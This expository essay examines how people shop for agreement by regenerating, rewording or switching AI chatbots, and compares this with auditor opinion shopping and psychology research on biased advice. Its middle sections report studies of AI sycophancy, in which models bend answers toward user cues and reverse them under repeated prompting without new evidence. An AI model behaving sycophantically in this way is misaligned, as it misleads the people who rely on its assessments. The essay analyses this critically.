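# Seeking confirmation from advisors and re-asking AI until it agrees

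## What it means to ask until the answer is yes

People who have mostly made up their minds often still ask for advice, and they tend to ask in ways that favor the answer they want. AI chatbots have made one form of this habit very easy, because a user who dislikes an answer can get another within seconds and keep asking until the chatbot agrees.

In an invented example, the director of a public benefits office faces an eleven-week backlog and wants an AI system to decide who is eligible, without a caseworker looking at the file. She describes the plan to a chatbot and asks whether it is wise. It answers no, because applicants would have no official who could explain a rejection, and the office would soon lose the staff able to spot mistakes. She regenerates the answer and gets another no, then rewrites the question to open with the backlog and gets a third. She then asks a different company's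 model, which replies that the plan is reasonable provided the office monitors error rates. She stops asking, and her memo to the board truthfully says that she consulted AI on the plan and received a favorable assessment.

The director is the *principal*, the person or body that is responsible for a decision and asks for advice on it. Each model she consults is an *advisor*, as a colleague or a consultant would be. *Confirmatory advice-seeking* means choosing whom to ask, or how to ask, so that the advice is likely to support a view the principal already holds. It can involve just one question. For example, chief executives of poorly performing companies are especially likely to seek advice but prefer insiders who will probably confirm what they think, according to a review of 65 studies that Cambridge Judge Business School summarized. *Shopping for agreement* is the narrower practice of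 asking repeatedly, stopping at the first approval and disregarding earlier refusals.

Companies shopped for favorable opinions before chatbots existed, a practice that auditors and their regulators call opinion shopping. In *The Accounting Profession*, a speech she gave as a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Peters (1985) described a case similar to the director's. Broadview Financial Corporation had counted a $4 million fee from a land sale as revenue, although the money came from a loan that Broadview had made to finance the purchase. When its auditors learned this, they indicated that the company should restate its accounts. Broadview took the question to four other large accounting firms, and the search ended with one that accepted its treatment. Approaching each new firm took time and risked attention from the regulator, whereas the director's three further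 attempts took her a few minutes.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A model can give different replies to the same words, so asking again can change the answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then draws one according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's reply to the director has reached the words "On balance, I would", and that the continuations leading to a no have a combined probability of 70 percent and those leading to a yes 30 percent. About three in ten of the replies that get this far will then favor her plan. Each token also becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so an early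 draw can affect which reasons appear in the rest of the reply.

Answers can still vary when the randomness is turned off and the software always picks the most probable token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. That order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which varies with how busy it is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can determine which one the software picks.

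When the director pressed the button for a second answer, she got another draw from the same set of probabilities. Nothing about the office had changed, and the new answer was not a correction of a flaw in the first. She could learn something about the model's assessment of the plan from the proportion of yeses and noes over many draws. A single draw is little evidence of that assessment, and weaker evidence still if she picked it for its verdict.

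She used three methods. The first was *regeneration*, in which the same model answers the same question again. Cloudscape Design System's *Response regeneration* (2025), Amazon Web Services' guidance for people who design chat interfaces, compares it to shuffling a deck of cards. The model receives exactly the same input, and the new response replaces the old one. The guidance separates this from typing "try again", which counts as a new message. Unlike regenerating, typing "try again" can hint that the first answer disappointed.

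*Rewording* means asking a model about the same decision in different words or with a different emphasis. "Should software reject applicants without human review?" and "Should we use AI to end an eleven-week wait?" can describe the same plan. People can do this without intending to. Leung and Urminsky (2025) report in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* that narrow searches limit how far people revise their beliefs, and that prompting users to correct for this themselves does little to help.

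*Model switching* takes the question to a different AI model, which may lean differently because of its training. It can be as quick as regeneration. In April 2025, GitHub announced that the retry button in its coding assistant could send the same prompt to another model of the user's choice (*Reload responses with other Copilot models on github.com*). The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which any of these methods changes the verdict. It can be highest on questions where a model is close to evenly divided.

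### Sycophancy, second opinions and argument

Most of the research on agreeable chatbots concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to bend an answer toward what the user seems to want. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a response counts as sycophantic only if three conditions hold: the user has given some cue to a belief or preference, the response shifts toward that cue, and the shift weakens grounding, scrutiny or appropriate correction. Regenerating the answer to a neutral question never meets the first condition, because the model receives the same neutral text each time. Asking until the answer is yes would therefore still work if developers removed sycophancy completely, provided that the model sometimes answers yes.

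The two often occur together. A question that opens with the backlog gives the AI a cue as well as another chance to answer differently, and so does a typed "try again". Li and colleagues count giving in to repeated prompting as a kind of sycophancy when the answer reverses without better evidence.

Sycophancy can also mislead by selection, as shopping does, without distorting any single answer. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a chatbot that could report only true facts. In each round the user voiced an opinion, and the chatbot drew a small set of facts and reported the one that most strengthened that opinion. The simulated users reasoned perfectly from what they saw. Over conversations of up to 100 rounds, some of them still became at least 99 percent sure of something false, though fewer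 than when the chatbot could also invent facts. Unlike in shopping, the chatbot did the selecting, and the user never saw the facts it withheld. The director saw all three refusals and left them out herself.

A genuine second opinion looks much like opinion shopping because in both cases the principal asks someone else. But in a genuine second opinion, a no can still stop the plan or at least force a closer look. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) cites two earlier accounting scholars, Espahbodi and Hendrickson, who made this distinction for managers who want a particular accounting treatment and reward the accountant who will accept it. In Peters's example of how a no gets lost, two savings and loan institutions had changed auditors after a dispute, and the new accountants never asked why their predecessors had disagreed, although professional standards required them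 to.

Opinion shopping is hard to detect from the final opinion, which slowed research on auditors for some time. Earlier American studies compared the departing auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first, found no general improvement, and concluded that shopping was futile. Lennox also used data on companies that had kept their auditors to estimate which opinion each company would probably have received if it had stayed and if it had switched. He attributed 17 percent of auditor dismissals in the United States between 1996 and 1998 to opinion shopping, though this figure depends on a statistical model of opinions that were never issued. Still, it seems to me that an approving answer has to be compared with the answers the principal avoided or discarded, as in this approach, and that the same applies to chatbots.

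With language models, carefully checking an answer and shopping for a yes can both involve rewording the prompt and switching models. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of researchers who use models to label texts, advises them never to rely on one model and one prompt, and to check whether a result holds across several. A researcher who follows this advice and finds that the result doesn't hold has to report that as a finding.

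A user may also argue, staying in one conversation and pressing the model until its answer changes. The model is then revising a single answer, and its earlier refusal stays on the screen and in the text from which it computes its next reply. The change may be proper, if the user has pointed out a real mistake, or it may be sycophancy. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, object that a single flip rate counts both alike. They replayed exchanges in which a model committed to an answer and the user replied with a scripted line, then replayed them with that line deleted. The comparison separates the effect of the objection from the variation that re-answering would have produced anyway. A principal who argues her way to a yes and quotes only the last reply also misleads her board, but a reader of the full conversation can judge whether her arguments justified the change, which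 isn't possible when she gets a yes by regenerating the answer.

### Sorting the hard cases

Whether someone is shopping for a yes depends on whether the answer determines when they stop asking, and whether they still count the refusals. For the first question, it helps to ask what the person would have done if the initial reply had been favorable. The director would have stopped at once, so she would ask again only after a no.

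Scientists face a similar problem in *p-hacking*, where a researcher varies the analysis until a result reaches statistical significance. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, describe the counterpart for language models, in which researchers adjust their prompts until the output fits the hypothesis. They list unreported failed prompts among the things that spoil such work. The traditional protection is preregistration, which *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes as committing to hypotheses and methods in advance. Full reporting also lets readers see the failed attempts.

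Suppose the director's first question was unclear. She wrote "AI to handle eligibility", and the chatbot interpreted this as a website that helps people guess whether they qualify. She can reasonably reword the question and drop the first answer, because it was about a different plan. But she might not have noticed the misreading if the chatbot had approved of the website, and in that case the unclear wording is an excuse for dropping an answer she didn't like.

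The case is harder when the director has left out a relevant fact. After the first no, the director remembers to add that any rejected applicant can appeal to a caseworker within a week. This bears directly on the objection, so a good advisor's answer should shift. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that one should judge such a change by the support available when the model made it, whether or not the new answer later proves right. By that standard, a yes after the added fact may be sound.

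A principal who searches her memory only after being refused will tend to find favorable facts and leave out others, such as a lawsuit against a similar system in the next county. Even if everything she adds is true, she started looking because she was refused and stopped when she got a yes. The model also has little means of checking what she says. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, a user's unsupported claim that a lookup tool had returned some answer swayed most models nearly as much as the tool's own output did. So adding a fact clears her of simply asking until the answer is yes only if the fact is true and she looked as hard for facts on the other side. The first refusal should stay in the file, next to the fact she added in response.

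Asking five models and following the majority is not shopping for a yes if the person asking chose five beforehand and would drop the plan after three noes. It becomes shopping if she sees a three-to-two vote against her and then decides it would be fairer to ask seven. Whether five models amount to five independent advisors is a separate question.

Someone who regenerates after a yes to see whether it holds risks losing an answer she wanted, which a shopper never does. If the second reply is a no, the honest count is one yes and one no. She would be shopping if she then regenerated the no until she got another yes. An opponent of the plan who regenerates every yes until he gets a no is also shopping, since no is the answer he wants.

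Some cases meet only half of the test. Suppose the director stops at the first yes but writes in her memo that three refusals preceded it. Her stopping rule was bad, but the board can allow for that. Or suppose she decides in advance to ask five advisors, asks them all, and shows the board only the one that approved. Her stopping rule was sound, but the board is as badly misled as if she had stopped at the first yes and hidden the refusals. Leaving out the refusals therefore seems more serious than using a bad stopping rule, which other people can correct for if they have the full record.

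Software can affect whether a refusal is kept as much as the principal does. GitHub's retry function keeps the earlier responses available for comparison. On OpenAI's user forum, a subscriber complained in *Restore previous-version toggles after Retry / Try again in ChatGPT Web* that a new attempt appeared to hide or overwrite the previous one. Another post, *Urgent regression* (2026), reported in August 2026 that the arrows for moving between versions appeared and disappeared when the page reloaded. These are individual users' accounts, and the fault may have been temporary. But a principal in that position could lose the refusals she received without deciding to discard them, and nobody who later opened the conversation would know that she had asked more than once.

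## How people choose advisors and discount those who disagree

People can end up with mostly agreeable advice by consulting sources that are likely to support them, or by consulting anyone and giving little weight to those who object. The benefits director did both when she took her question to another company's model and left three refusals out of her memo. A manager who invites a known critic to every meeting but never changes her mind does only the second.

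Psychologists use different experiments to study how people choose advisors and how much weight they give to advice. In the first kind, researchers offer people both supporting and opposing sources and record which ones they choose. In the second, researchers control what advice people receive and measure how much it changes their opinions.

### Choosing what to read

Most of the evidence on how people choose sources concerns written information. In a typical experiment, participants first take a position, for example by deciding whether the defendant in a mock trial is guilty. They then see a list of article titles, half supporting their verdict and half contradicting it, and pick the ones they want to read. Psychologists call a preference for the supporting titles a *congeniality bias*.

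Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined 91 studies of this kind, with just under 8,000 participants. They found a moderate average bias of d = 0.36, where d is the difference between people's selection of supporting and opposing items, measured in standard deviations, and zero would mean no preference. They also converted this to an odds ratio of 1.92, using the approximation d = ln(odds ratio) / 1.81.

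Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, describe that figure as 1.92 supporting pieces of information for every opposing one. This is correct if people must take one of two items, since about 66 in 100 would then take the supporting one. But many experiments let people take as many items as they like. In those experiments, someone who took half of the opposing items would take about 66 percent of the supporting ones, or only 1.3 supporting items for each opposing one. People still chose a good share of opposing items.

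The average also hides large differences between situations. The table gives the average bias in studies that varied each condition.

| Condition | d when it holds | d when the reverse holds | Groups of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong commitment to the position | 0.43 | 0.15 | 54 and 9 |
| Closed-minded participants | 0.69 | 0.11 | 6 and 6 |
| Low confidence in the position | 0.53 | 0.19 | 20 and 30 |
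| Position tied to lasting values | 0.80 | 0.33 | 6 and 6 |
| Supporting information of high quality | 0.55 | −0.01 | 8 and 8 |
| Supporting information more useful than opposing | 0.54 | −0.39 | 17 and 11 |

Hart and colleagues counted participants as strongly committed if, for instance, they had put a lot of time into their position or expected to justify it to an audience. A director drafting a memo for her board fits that description. People who doubt they could answer an objection may prefer not to hear one, which would explain the result for confidence.

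The bias reverses in the last row, where participants preferred opposing information because it was more useful for the task. Some, for example, were preparing for a debate and needed to know what the other side would argue. A practical reason can therefore be enough to get people to look at opposing views, though someone who studies objections in order to rebut them may have no intention of changing her mind.

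The bias was about as large when the issue could affect participants' own lives as when it couldn't. A recent challenge didn't clearly increase it either. In one experiment by Frey, participants decided whether to extend a store manager's contract, and those who then read opposing material searched more one-sidedly afterwards than those who read supporting material. Across all the studies, though, people who had just been challenged showed no more bias (0.27) than people who had been neither challenged nor supported (0.38). The bias was smallest among people who had just received support (0.16).

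These results apply only partly to chatbots. Most of the participants were university students, and Hart and colleagues left out experiments in which people choose what to ask. In such an experiment, someone who wants to know whether a stranger is an extravert may ask "Do you enjoy parties?" and still hear a no. We can therefore learn little from the meta-analysis about rewording, where the user chooses the question and the model supplies the answer.

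It also leaves open when one-sided searching begins. Chaxel and colleagues asked participants to consider products such as a digital camera or a stay at a resort hotel, move a slider to show which way they were leaning, and then select user reviews to read. In three studies, participants who had not yet chosen showed no preference for reviews that supported their leaning, and they reported aiming for a balance of positive and negative ones. The third study also looked at what participants read after choosing, and found that they then preferred reviews that supported their choice.

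Earlier experiments often found that people searched one-sidedly before their final choice, but several of those experiments had asked for a "preliminary decision", which may already have felt like a commitment. If so, a principal who searches only for support has probably decided, even if she says she is still weighing her options. Biased interpretation starts earlier than biased searching, since participants in all three studies interpreted the reviews they had selected in favor of the option they were leaning toward, even while their selection was balanced.

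### Deciding on someone else's behalf

A principal in an organization usually decides for other people, which might make her more careful. Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2005), in *Giving Advice or Making Decisions in Someone Else's Place*, tested this at the University of Munich with a real choice between a bottle of champagne and a lottery ticket. Some students chose a gift for themselves. Others briefly interviewed a fellow student, then either recommended a gift, which the fellow student could refuse, or made a choice that the fellow student had to accept. All of them stated an initial choice, then saw the titles of 16 arguments, half for that choice and half against it, and could select as many as they wanted to read.

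Students choosing for themselves took an average of 3.0 more supporting than opposing items. Those who only made a recommendation were more balanced, taking 1.6 more. Those who made a binding choice for a fellow student were the most one-sided, taking 4.2 more, though the difference between them and the students choosing for themselves was not statistically significant. The students making binding choices had a reason to be accurate, since they would win both gifts if they picked the one their fellow student preferred.

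A second experiment suggests why they searched this way. Half of the participants expected to meet the fellow student again and explain themselves, and half expected to leave without another meeting. Among those making a binding choice, participants who expected to explain it took 2.1 more supporting than opposing items, while those who didn't took 1.2 more opposing than supporting items. Power over another person's outcome seems to have made them careful, but expecting to defend the choice made them collect arguments for it.

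A director who must answer to a board might search more one-sidedly than one who answers to nobody, even though organizations often rely on a duty to explain decisions as a safeguard. The evidence is thin, with about 15 students in each condition and only a gift at stake. The timing probably matters too, because the students had already stated a choice when they began to search. Jonas and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had kept their opinion private leaned toward their audience's known view.

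The results are more encouraging about advisors. When they only had to recommend something, they searched for information more evenly than people deciding for themselves. But in an earlier study by Jonas and Frey, participants playing travel agents searched evenly and then passed on mostly the information that supported their recommendation, while those playing friends passed on both sides.

### Turning to political allies

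The evidence on how people choose advisors is more mixed than the evidence on how they choose what to read. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) reports two online experiments in which Americans had a financial reason to find the best advisor. Participants sorted colored shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". Between shapes, they said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that a lower voting age would interest young people in politics. After each answer, they saw the response of one of four computer programs, which the researchers presented as earlier participants.

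Two of the sources agreed with the participant on 80 percent of the political statements, and the other two on 20 percent. Within each pair, one source classified 80 percent of the shapes correctly and the other 50 percent, which is chance level. Participants then did 120 more rounds with shapes alone. In each round they gave an answer, chose which of two sources to consult, saw its answer and could then change their own. No rule determined which shapes were blaps, so participants couldn't learn the task and had good reason to consult an accurate source.

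With no preference, participants would have picked each source 25 percent of the time. In the first experiment, they picked the accurate ally 33 percent of the time, the guessing ally 30 percent, the accurate opponent 24 percent and the guessing opponent 13 percent. In the second, the shares were 33, 27, 23 and 18 percent, in the same order. Accuracy and politics both affected the choice in each experiment. Participants picked the guessing ally more often than the accurate opponent both times, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first experiment.

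The participants seem to have misjudged who was good at the task. In both experiments they rated the ally who was guessing as more competent with shapes than the opponent who was accurate, by 69 to 63 and by 67 to 62 on a scale from 0 to 100. These ratings explained part of their preference for allies. In the first experiment, the ratings also explained why allies had more influence once consulted. When a source disagreed with them about a shape, participants changed their answer 57 percent of the time if the source was the guessing ally and 42 percent if it was the guessing opponent.

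Allies agreed with participants about the shapes about half the time, as often as opponents did, so consulting an ally brought no extra confirmation. A person could therefore choose like-minded advisors because she believes they are the most competent people available, not because she wants them to agree with her. But they will probably agree with her anyway if she asks about something more closely related to their shared outlook than classifying shapes. Whether they are still worth asking depends on what she can learn from their agreement.

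The experiments may exaggerate how common the mistake is. Participants went on to the main task only if they had correctly learned which sources shared their politics, as 97 of 154 did in the first experiment and 101 of 186 did in the second. Those who hadn't learned this would presumably have had less reason to favor the sources who agreed with them politically.

### Chief executives of struggling companies

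The best-known study of real decision-makers is *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends* (McDonald and Westphal, 2003). In January 1999, McDonald and Westphal sent a questionnaire to the chief executives of 600 large industrial and service companies. Of these, 253 (42 percent) replied, and 241 had complete data. The executives reported how often in the past year they had sought advice on strategy from top managers at other companies, named these managers, and said whether each was a friend or an acquaintance. The researchers recorded whether each advisor worked in the same industry and shared the executive's professional background, such as finance or marketing.

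Self-reports like these can be unreliable, so the researchers also questioned directors inside the companies and the advisors the executives had named. Their accounts closely matched the executives' answers.

On average, the executives had sought outside advice about nine times in the year. About 74 percent of these consultations were with friends and 75 percent with people in the same industry. When a company's stock-market value was low relative to the book value of its equity, compared with others in its industry, its chief executive consulted friends more and non-friends less. These executives also consulted people in their industry more and people outside it less. They turned more to people with their own professional background too, but didn't consult people from other backgrounds significantly less.

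Poor company performance generally did not affect how often chief executives asked for advice, so Cambridge Judge Business School's summary, which describes executives of struggling companies as especially likely to seek it, needs qualifying. Whom they asked changed only modestly. The coefficients imply that the chief executive of a company performing one standard deviation below average would consult friends about 11 percent more often, or less than one extra conversation a year.

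McDonald and Westphal then measured how much each company changed its spread across product markets and countries over the next two years. Companies changed less when their chief executives had relied more on friends, and more when the executives had consulted more people who were not friends. Both patterns were stronger at companies that had performed poorly, the companies one would most expect to reconsider their strategy.

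Among companies that had been doing badly, those whose executives relied more on advice from friends and similar executives also had lower market value three and four years later. Most of this link disappeared when the researchers accounted for how much the companies had changed strategy. This fits their explanation that friends reassured the executives, who then kept strategies that needed changing.

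A survey can't prove that explanation, because nobody assigned the executives to ask friends or strangers. McDonald and Westphal could establish the order of events and rule out some alternatives. The shift toward friends remained after they accounted for each executive's earlier habits. The advice did not predict performance one or two years later, so bad advice is unlikely to have caused the poor results. In a later survey with complete data for 123 executives, they found the expected relationship for five of six measures of advice. They also adjusted for conditions in each industry.

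These checks don't rule out other explanations. An executive who privately knows that the company has few good options might talk to friends and also keep the strategy unchanged, and the company would then perform poorly whatever anyone had advised. A struggling executive may also confide in friends because admitting problems to anyone else is risky.

The survey's main limitation is that it recorded whom the executives asked but not what they heard. McDonald and Westphal infer that friends approved of the existing strategy from other research, which finds that friends tend to share beliefs and support each other. They consider the objection that friends give blunt criticism, and answer that even an honest friend will often agree because he sees the business the same way. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Their theory also doesn't require that the executives knowingly looked for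 agreement. They argue that uncertainty makes people identify more strongly with their own group and overrate its members' expertise, much as Marks's participants overrated their political allies.

Researchers have found the bias more consistently when people choose articles than when they choose advisors. One possible reason is that a title usually shows which side an article takes, while someone who wants a supportive advisor has to guess who will agree. Chatbots remove much of this uncertainty because a user can see several verdicts before deciding which one to keep, which makes the choice more like picking articles by their titles.

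### How far advice moves people

Even people who hear from a critic may not take much notice. Researchers usually measure this with numerical estimates, using the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a share of the distance between the advice and her first estimate:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, gives the example of a participant who has to say when the Suez Canal opened. Her first estimate is 1905, and an advisor says 1830. If she then settles on 1885, she has moved 20 years out of a possible 75, so the weight of advice is 20 ÷ 75, or about 0.27. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice, 0.5 if she went halfway and 1 if she adopted it completely.

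This was also the average weight in Yaniv's first study, in which 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events. For each event, they saw a randomly chosen student's estimate and could revise their own. Yaniv paid a bonus for accuracy. All but two of the students gave the advice an average weight below 0.5, although they had no general reason to think the other students' estimates were worse than their own. In the example, giving both estimates equal weight would have been far better. The canal opened in 1869, so the midpoint between 1905 and 1830 is off by less than two years, while 1885 is off by 16.

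Yaniv also found that more knowledgeable participants discounted advice more, and that participants gave advice less weight the further it was from their first estimate. He illustrates the second effect with someone who thinks two places are 10 miles apart. An advisor who says 15 miles may persuade her to raise her estimate a little. If another says 80, she has to conclude that either she or the advisor has made a serious mistake, and she may well decide it was the advisor.

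People also seem to discount the advisors in a group who disagree with them most. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, gave participants two, four or eight other students' estimates for each question and compared their final answers with those predicted by several simple rules. With four or eight estimates, the best fit was *egocentric trimming*, in which people drop the one or two opinions furthest from their own and average the rest, including their own. With only two estimates, the median of the participant's own estimate and the two others fitted slightly better.

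Participants also kept their first estimate unchanged in roughly four cases out of ten, although fewer than 5 percent of first estimates were correct. Advice still reduced their average error, by 27 percent with two opinions and by 33 percent with eight. But when they had four or eight opinions, they would have done better to drop those furthest from the group as a whole, or to take the median.

The director could have misled herself in this way even if she had kept every answer. She would be trimming egocentrically if she dismissed the three refusals as outliers because they were far from her own view, even though the one approval was the outlier among the four answers.

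In a second experiment, Yaniv and Milyavsky constructed two pieces of advice for each participant, one close to the participant's first estimate and one further away. If participants had weighted all three opinions equally, their own would have counted for one third, but its average weight was 0.71, and 0.83 among the more knowledgeable half. In most of the analyses, participants relied more on the near advice than on the far advice, but in one, the less knowledgeable half made more use of the far advice.

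It is still unclear how steadily the weight people give advice declines as the advice gets further from their initial estimate. Minson and colleagues (2011) also found that people gave distant advice less weight. But in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze and colleagues (2015) review these earlier tests and conclude from their own experiments that the use of advice depends on distance in a more complex way.

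The distance between the advice and a person's own estimate may also affect how many people they ask. In *Seeking advice*, participants could collect as many opinions as they liked, and the researchers predicted that they would collect more when the advice was far from their own estimate. People who keep asking after a surprising answer are not necessarily looking for someone who agrees with them.

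### When discounting is reasonable

People may have good grounds for trusting their own judgment more than an advisor's. Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can recall the evidence behind their own estimates but usually hear only the advisor's conclusion. If they weight each opinion by the evidence they can see, they will give their own more weight. This also explains why knowledgeable people discount advice more, since they can recall more in support of their view. They may be right to do so if they know more than the advisor.

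Giving less weight to advice that is further from one's own opinion can be rational. Ravazzolo and Røisland (2010), in *Why do people give less weight to advice the further it is from their initial opinion?*, show that this can follow from sound statistical reasoning when a person knows her own competence better than the advisor's, because the distance is then evidence about the advisor's competence.

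In an invented example, a principal knows that her estimates of historical dates have a typical error of 10 years. Her advisor is either careful, with the same typical error, or careless, with a typical error of 60 years, and she thinks both equally likely. If their estimates differ by 15 years, the probability that the advisor is careful rises to about 72 percent, assuming that errors follow a normal distribution. The best weight for the advice is then about 0.37. If the estimates differ by 75 years, the advisor is almost certainly careless, and the best weight falls to about 0.03. A principal who uses these weights gives the more distant advice much less weight without any wish to protect her own opinion.

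This shows that discounting can be rational, but not that people usually discount by the right amount. In the experiments with students' estimates, they clearly didn't, because they would have been more accurate if they had used other people's opinions more evenly. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) argue that simply having an opinion beforehand biases how people weight opinions, and that they lose more accuracy when several other opinions are available.

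The defense also fails when the director regenerates the answer. She might say that the chatbot's refusal was so far from her own informed view that the chatbot is probably a poor advisor. But if she regenerates the answer until the same model approves, the approval comes from that same poor advisor, and she has no more reason to trust it than the refusal. Switching models is somewhat easier to defend because a different model could be more competent, but she would need some evidence of this besides its agreement with her.

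Weight of advice is limited for questions like hers because it only measures changes in a numerical estimate. It misses the effect of advice that exactly matches the first estimate, even if such advice makes a person much more confident. *Confirmation bias in the utilization of others' opinion strength* (Kappes, Harvey and colleagues, 2020) used yes-or-no judgments instead. Participants judged whether a house's price was above or below a given amount and bet up to 60 cents on their answer. They then saw their partner's answer and bet, and could change the size of their own bet.

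When the partner agreed, participants raised their bets, and they raised them more if the partner had bet heavily. When the partner disagreed, the size of the partner's bet made little difference. Participants evidently understood that a large bet meant a confident partner, since they used that information when the partner agreed with them.

This is harder to excuse on the grounds that people can't see an advisor's reasons, because participants couldn't see their partner's reasons when the two agreed, either. A participant might suspect that a partner who disagrees and bets heavily is just overconfident, which would justify some caution. Still, if principals treat advice the same way, an advisor who is certain a plan will fail sways them little more than one with mild doubts, while a more enthusiastic supporter does sway them more.

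## What a yes is worth from a friendly advisor and after repeated asking

People can have good reason to consult like-minded advisors. When an advisor approves of most plans, a decision maker learns little from his approval, but his refusal is a strong warning. In *The value of biased information*, the political scientist Calvert (1985) studied how a fully rational decision maker would use advice that takes resources to obtain and is sometimes wrong. He showed that under reasonable conditions she should seek out like-minded sources, a practice called selective exposure that psychologists usually treat as a failing. His result doesn't require that biased advice be easier to obtain or that she enjoy hearing it.

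*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the argument to foreign policy, where leaders have to answer for their mistakes. An unexpected recommendation from a biased advisor can warn a leader that a proposal would do harm before she adopts it. Myers argues that a neutral advisor can't provide this warning.

### Why a friend's refusal can matter more

Suppose for simplicity that every plan is either good or bad. The *likelihood ratio* of an answer is how much more probable that answer is if the plan is good than if it is bad. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

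odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

where the odds are the chance that the plan is good divided by the chance that it is bad. A principal who is 80 percent confident in her plan has odds of 4. The table shows how three invented advisors would change her confidence.

| Advisor | Approves good plans | Approves bad plans | Her confidence after a yes | Her confidence after a no |
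|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 95% | 60% | 86% | 33% |
| Neutral | 70% | 30% | 90% | 63% |
| Critical | 40% | 5% | 97% | 72% |

The friendly advisor refuses 5 percent of good plans and 40 percent of bad ones, so his no has a likelihood ratio of 1/8 and cuts the odds that her plan is good from 4 to 0.5. If she goes ahead whenever a plan is more likely good than bad, his no is the only answer in the table that can stop her. The critic's yes raises her confidence the most, but it doesn't change her decision because she would have gone ahead without it.

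Without advice, she would go ahead every time and be right 80 percent of the time. Following the friendly advisor raises that to 84 percent (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40). The other two advisors can't improve her decisions, even though the neutral one is slightly more accurate than the friendly one when good and bad plans are equally common.

The advantage depends on how confident she is at the start and how confident she needs to be to proceed. If a bad plan would do so much harm that she needs to be 70 percent confident, the neutral advisor's no would stop her too. By the same reasoning, a principal who doubts her plan should ask someone inclined to reject it, since only an unexpected yes could change her mind.

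Some AI models are friendly advisors in this sense. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs, and compared the models' verdicts with those of human experts. Most of the models approved more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. If we take these limits as the actual rates, the likelihood ratio is 0.96 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3, for a yes and 0.04 ÷ 0.25, or about 1/6, for a no. A principal who started out 80 percent confident would rise to only 84 percent after a yes, or fall to 39 percent after a no.

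The study tested models from 2024 and 2025 on a single task, and their results varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5 percent of the invalid feedback, but it approved less of the valid feedback than any other model. Jain and colleagues used the imbalance to improve their estimates of how much of each model's feedback was valid. They rejected an item if at least four of the 14 judges objected, which reduced the largest error from 4.8 percent under majority voting to 2.8 percent. Asking repeatedly until an AI agrees does the reverse, because it lets one approval override any number of objections.

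### Choosing between sources that lean opposite ways

Montanari and Nunnari's *Audi Alteram Partem* (2024) works out when a rational person should ask a source biased toward what she already believes, and tests whether people do. In the experiment, a computer drew a ball from an urn of ten blue and red balls, and participants guessed its color. They knew how many balls of each color the urn held, and blue was always more common. Before guessing, they could consult either a blue expert or a red expert. Some experts of each kind knew the ball's color and reported it truthfully. The others didn't know it and always named their own color.

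A blue expert who says "red" must therefore be informed, so the ball is certainly red. If he says "blue", he may be informed or just naming his favorite. Let π be the probability that the ball is blue, and let λB and λR be the shares of blue and red experts who are uninformed. Someone who follows a blue expert guesses wrong only if the ball is red and the expert is uninformed, which has probability (1 − π)λB. Someone who follows a red expert guesses wrong with probability πλR. The red expert is thus the better choice only if

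λR < ((1 − π) ÷ π) × λB

Since π is more than one half, the fraction on the right is less than 1. When both kinds of expert are equally reliable, a rational participant should ask the blue one, who leans toward what she already believes. She should ask the red expert only if he is sufficiently more reliable, and the more confident she is at the start, the more reliable he has to be.

Montanari and Nunnari ran the experiment online with 201 Americans, who played five rounds each and could earn an extra dollar for a correct guess. The table compares error rates derived from the model with how often participants asked the blue expert. Where a red expert is too unreliable for his answer of "red" to justify changing one's guess, the error rate is the same as if one ignored him.

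| Chance that the ball is blue | Uninformed experts (blue, red) | Best possible error rate after asking blue | Best possible error rate after asking red | Decisions to ask blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50%, 50% | 20% | 30% | 66% |
| 80% | 50%, 50% | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 60% | 70%, 30% | 28% | 18% | 24% |
| 80% | 70%, 30% | 14% | 20% | 24% |

Most participants chose the better expert in the first three versions. But even when the experts were equally reliable, participants consulted the opposing one in about a third of decisions, which was too often. In the last version, they consulted him about three quarters of the time, although he was the worse choice. Participants in that version would have guessed more accurately if they had ignored the experts and always said blue.

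Participants seem to have followed a simple rule of asking whichever expert was more reliable, and to have paid little attention to how likely blue was at the start. They also made too little use of the most valuable answer, a blue expert saying "red". That answer proved that the ball was red, but participants still guessed blue at least 14 percent of the time in every version.

The researchers assigned the starting odds in this experiment, so no participant had a plan of her own to defend. We can't use it to estimate how often managers listen to critics. It shows that asking a like-minded source may be sound reasoning, and that hearing the other side can be a mistake when the only aim is to be right. So asking a friend isn't enough to show that someone is shopping for agreement.

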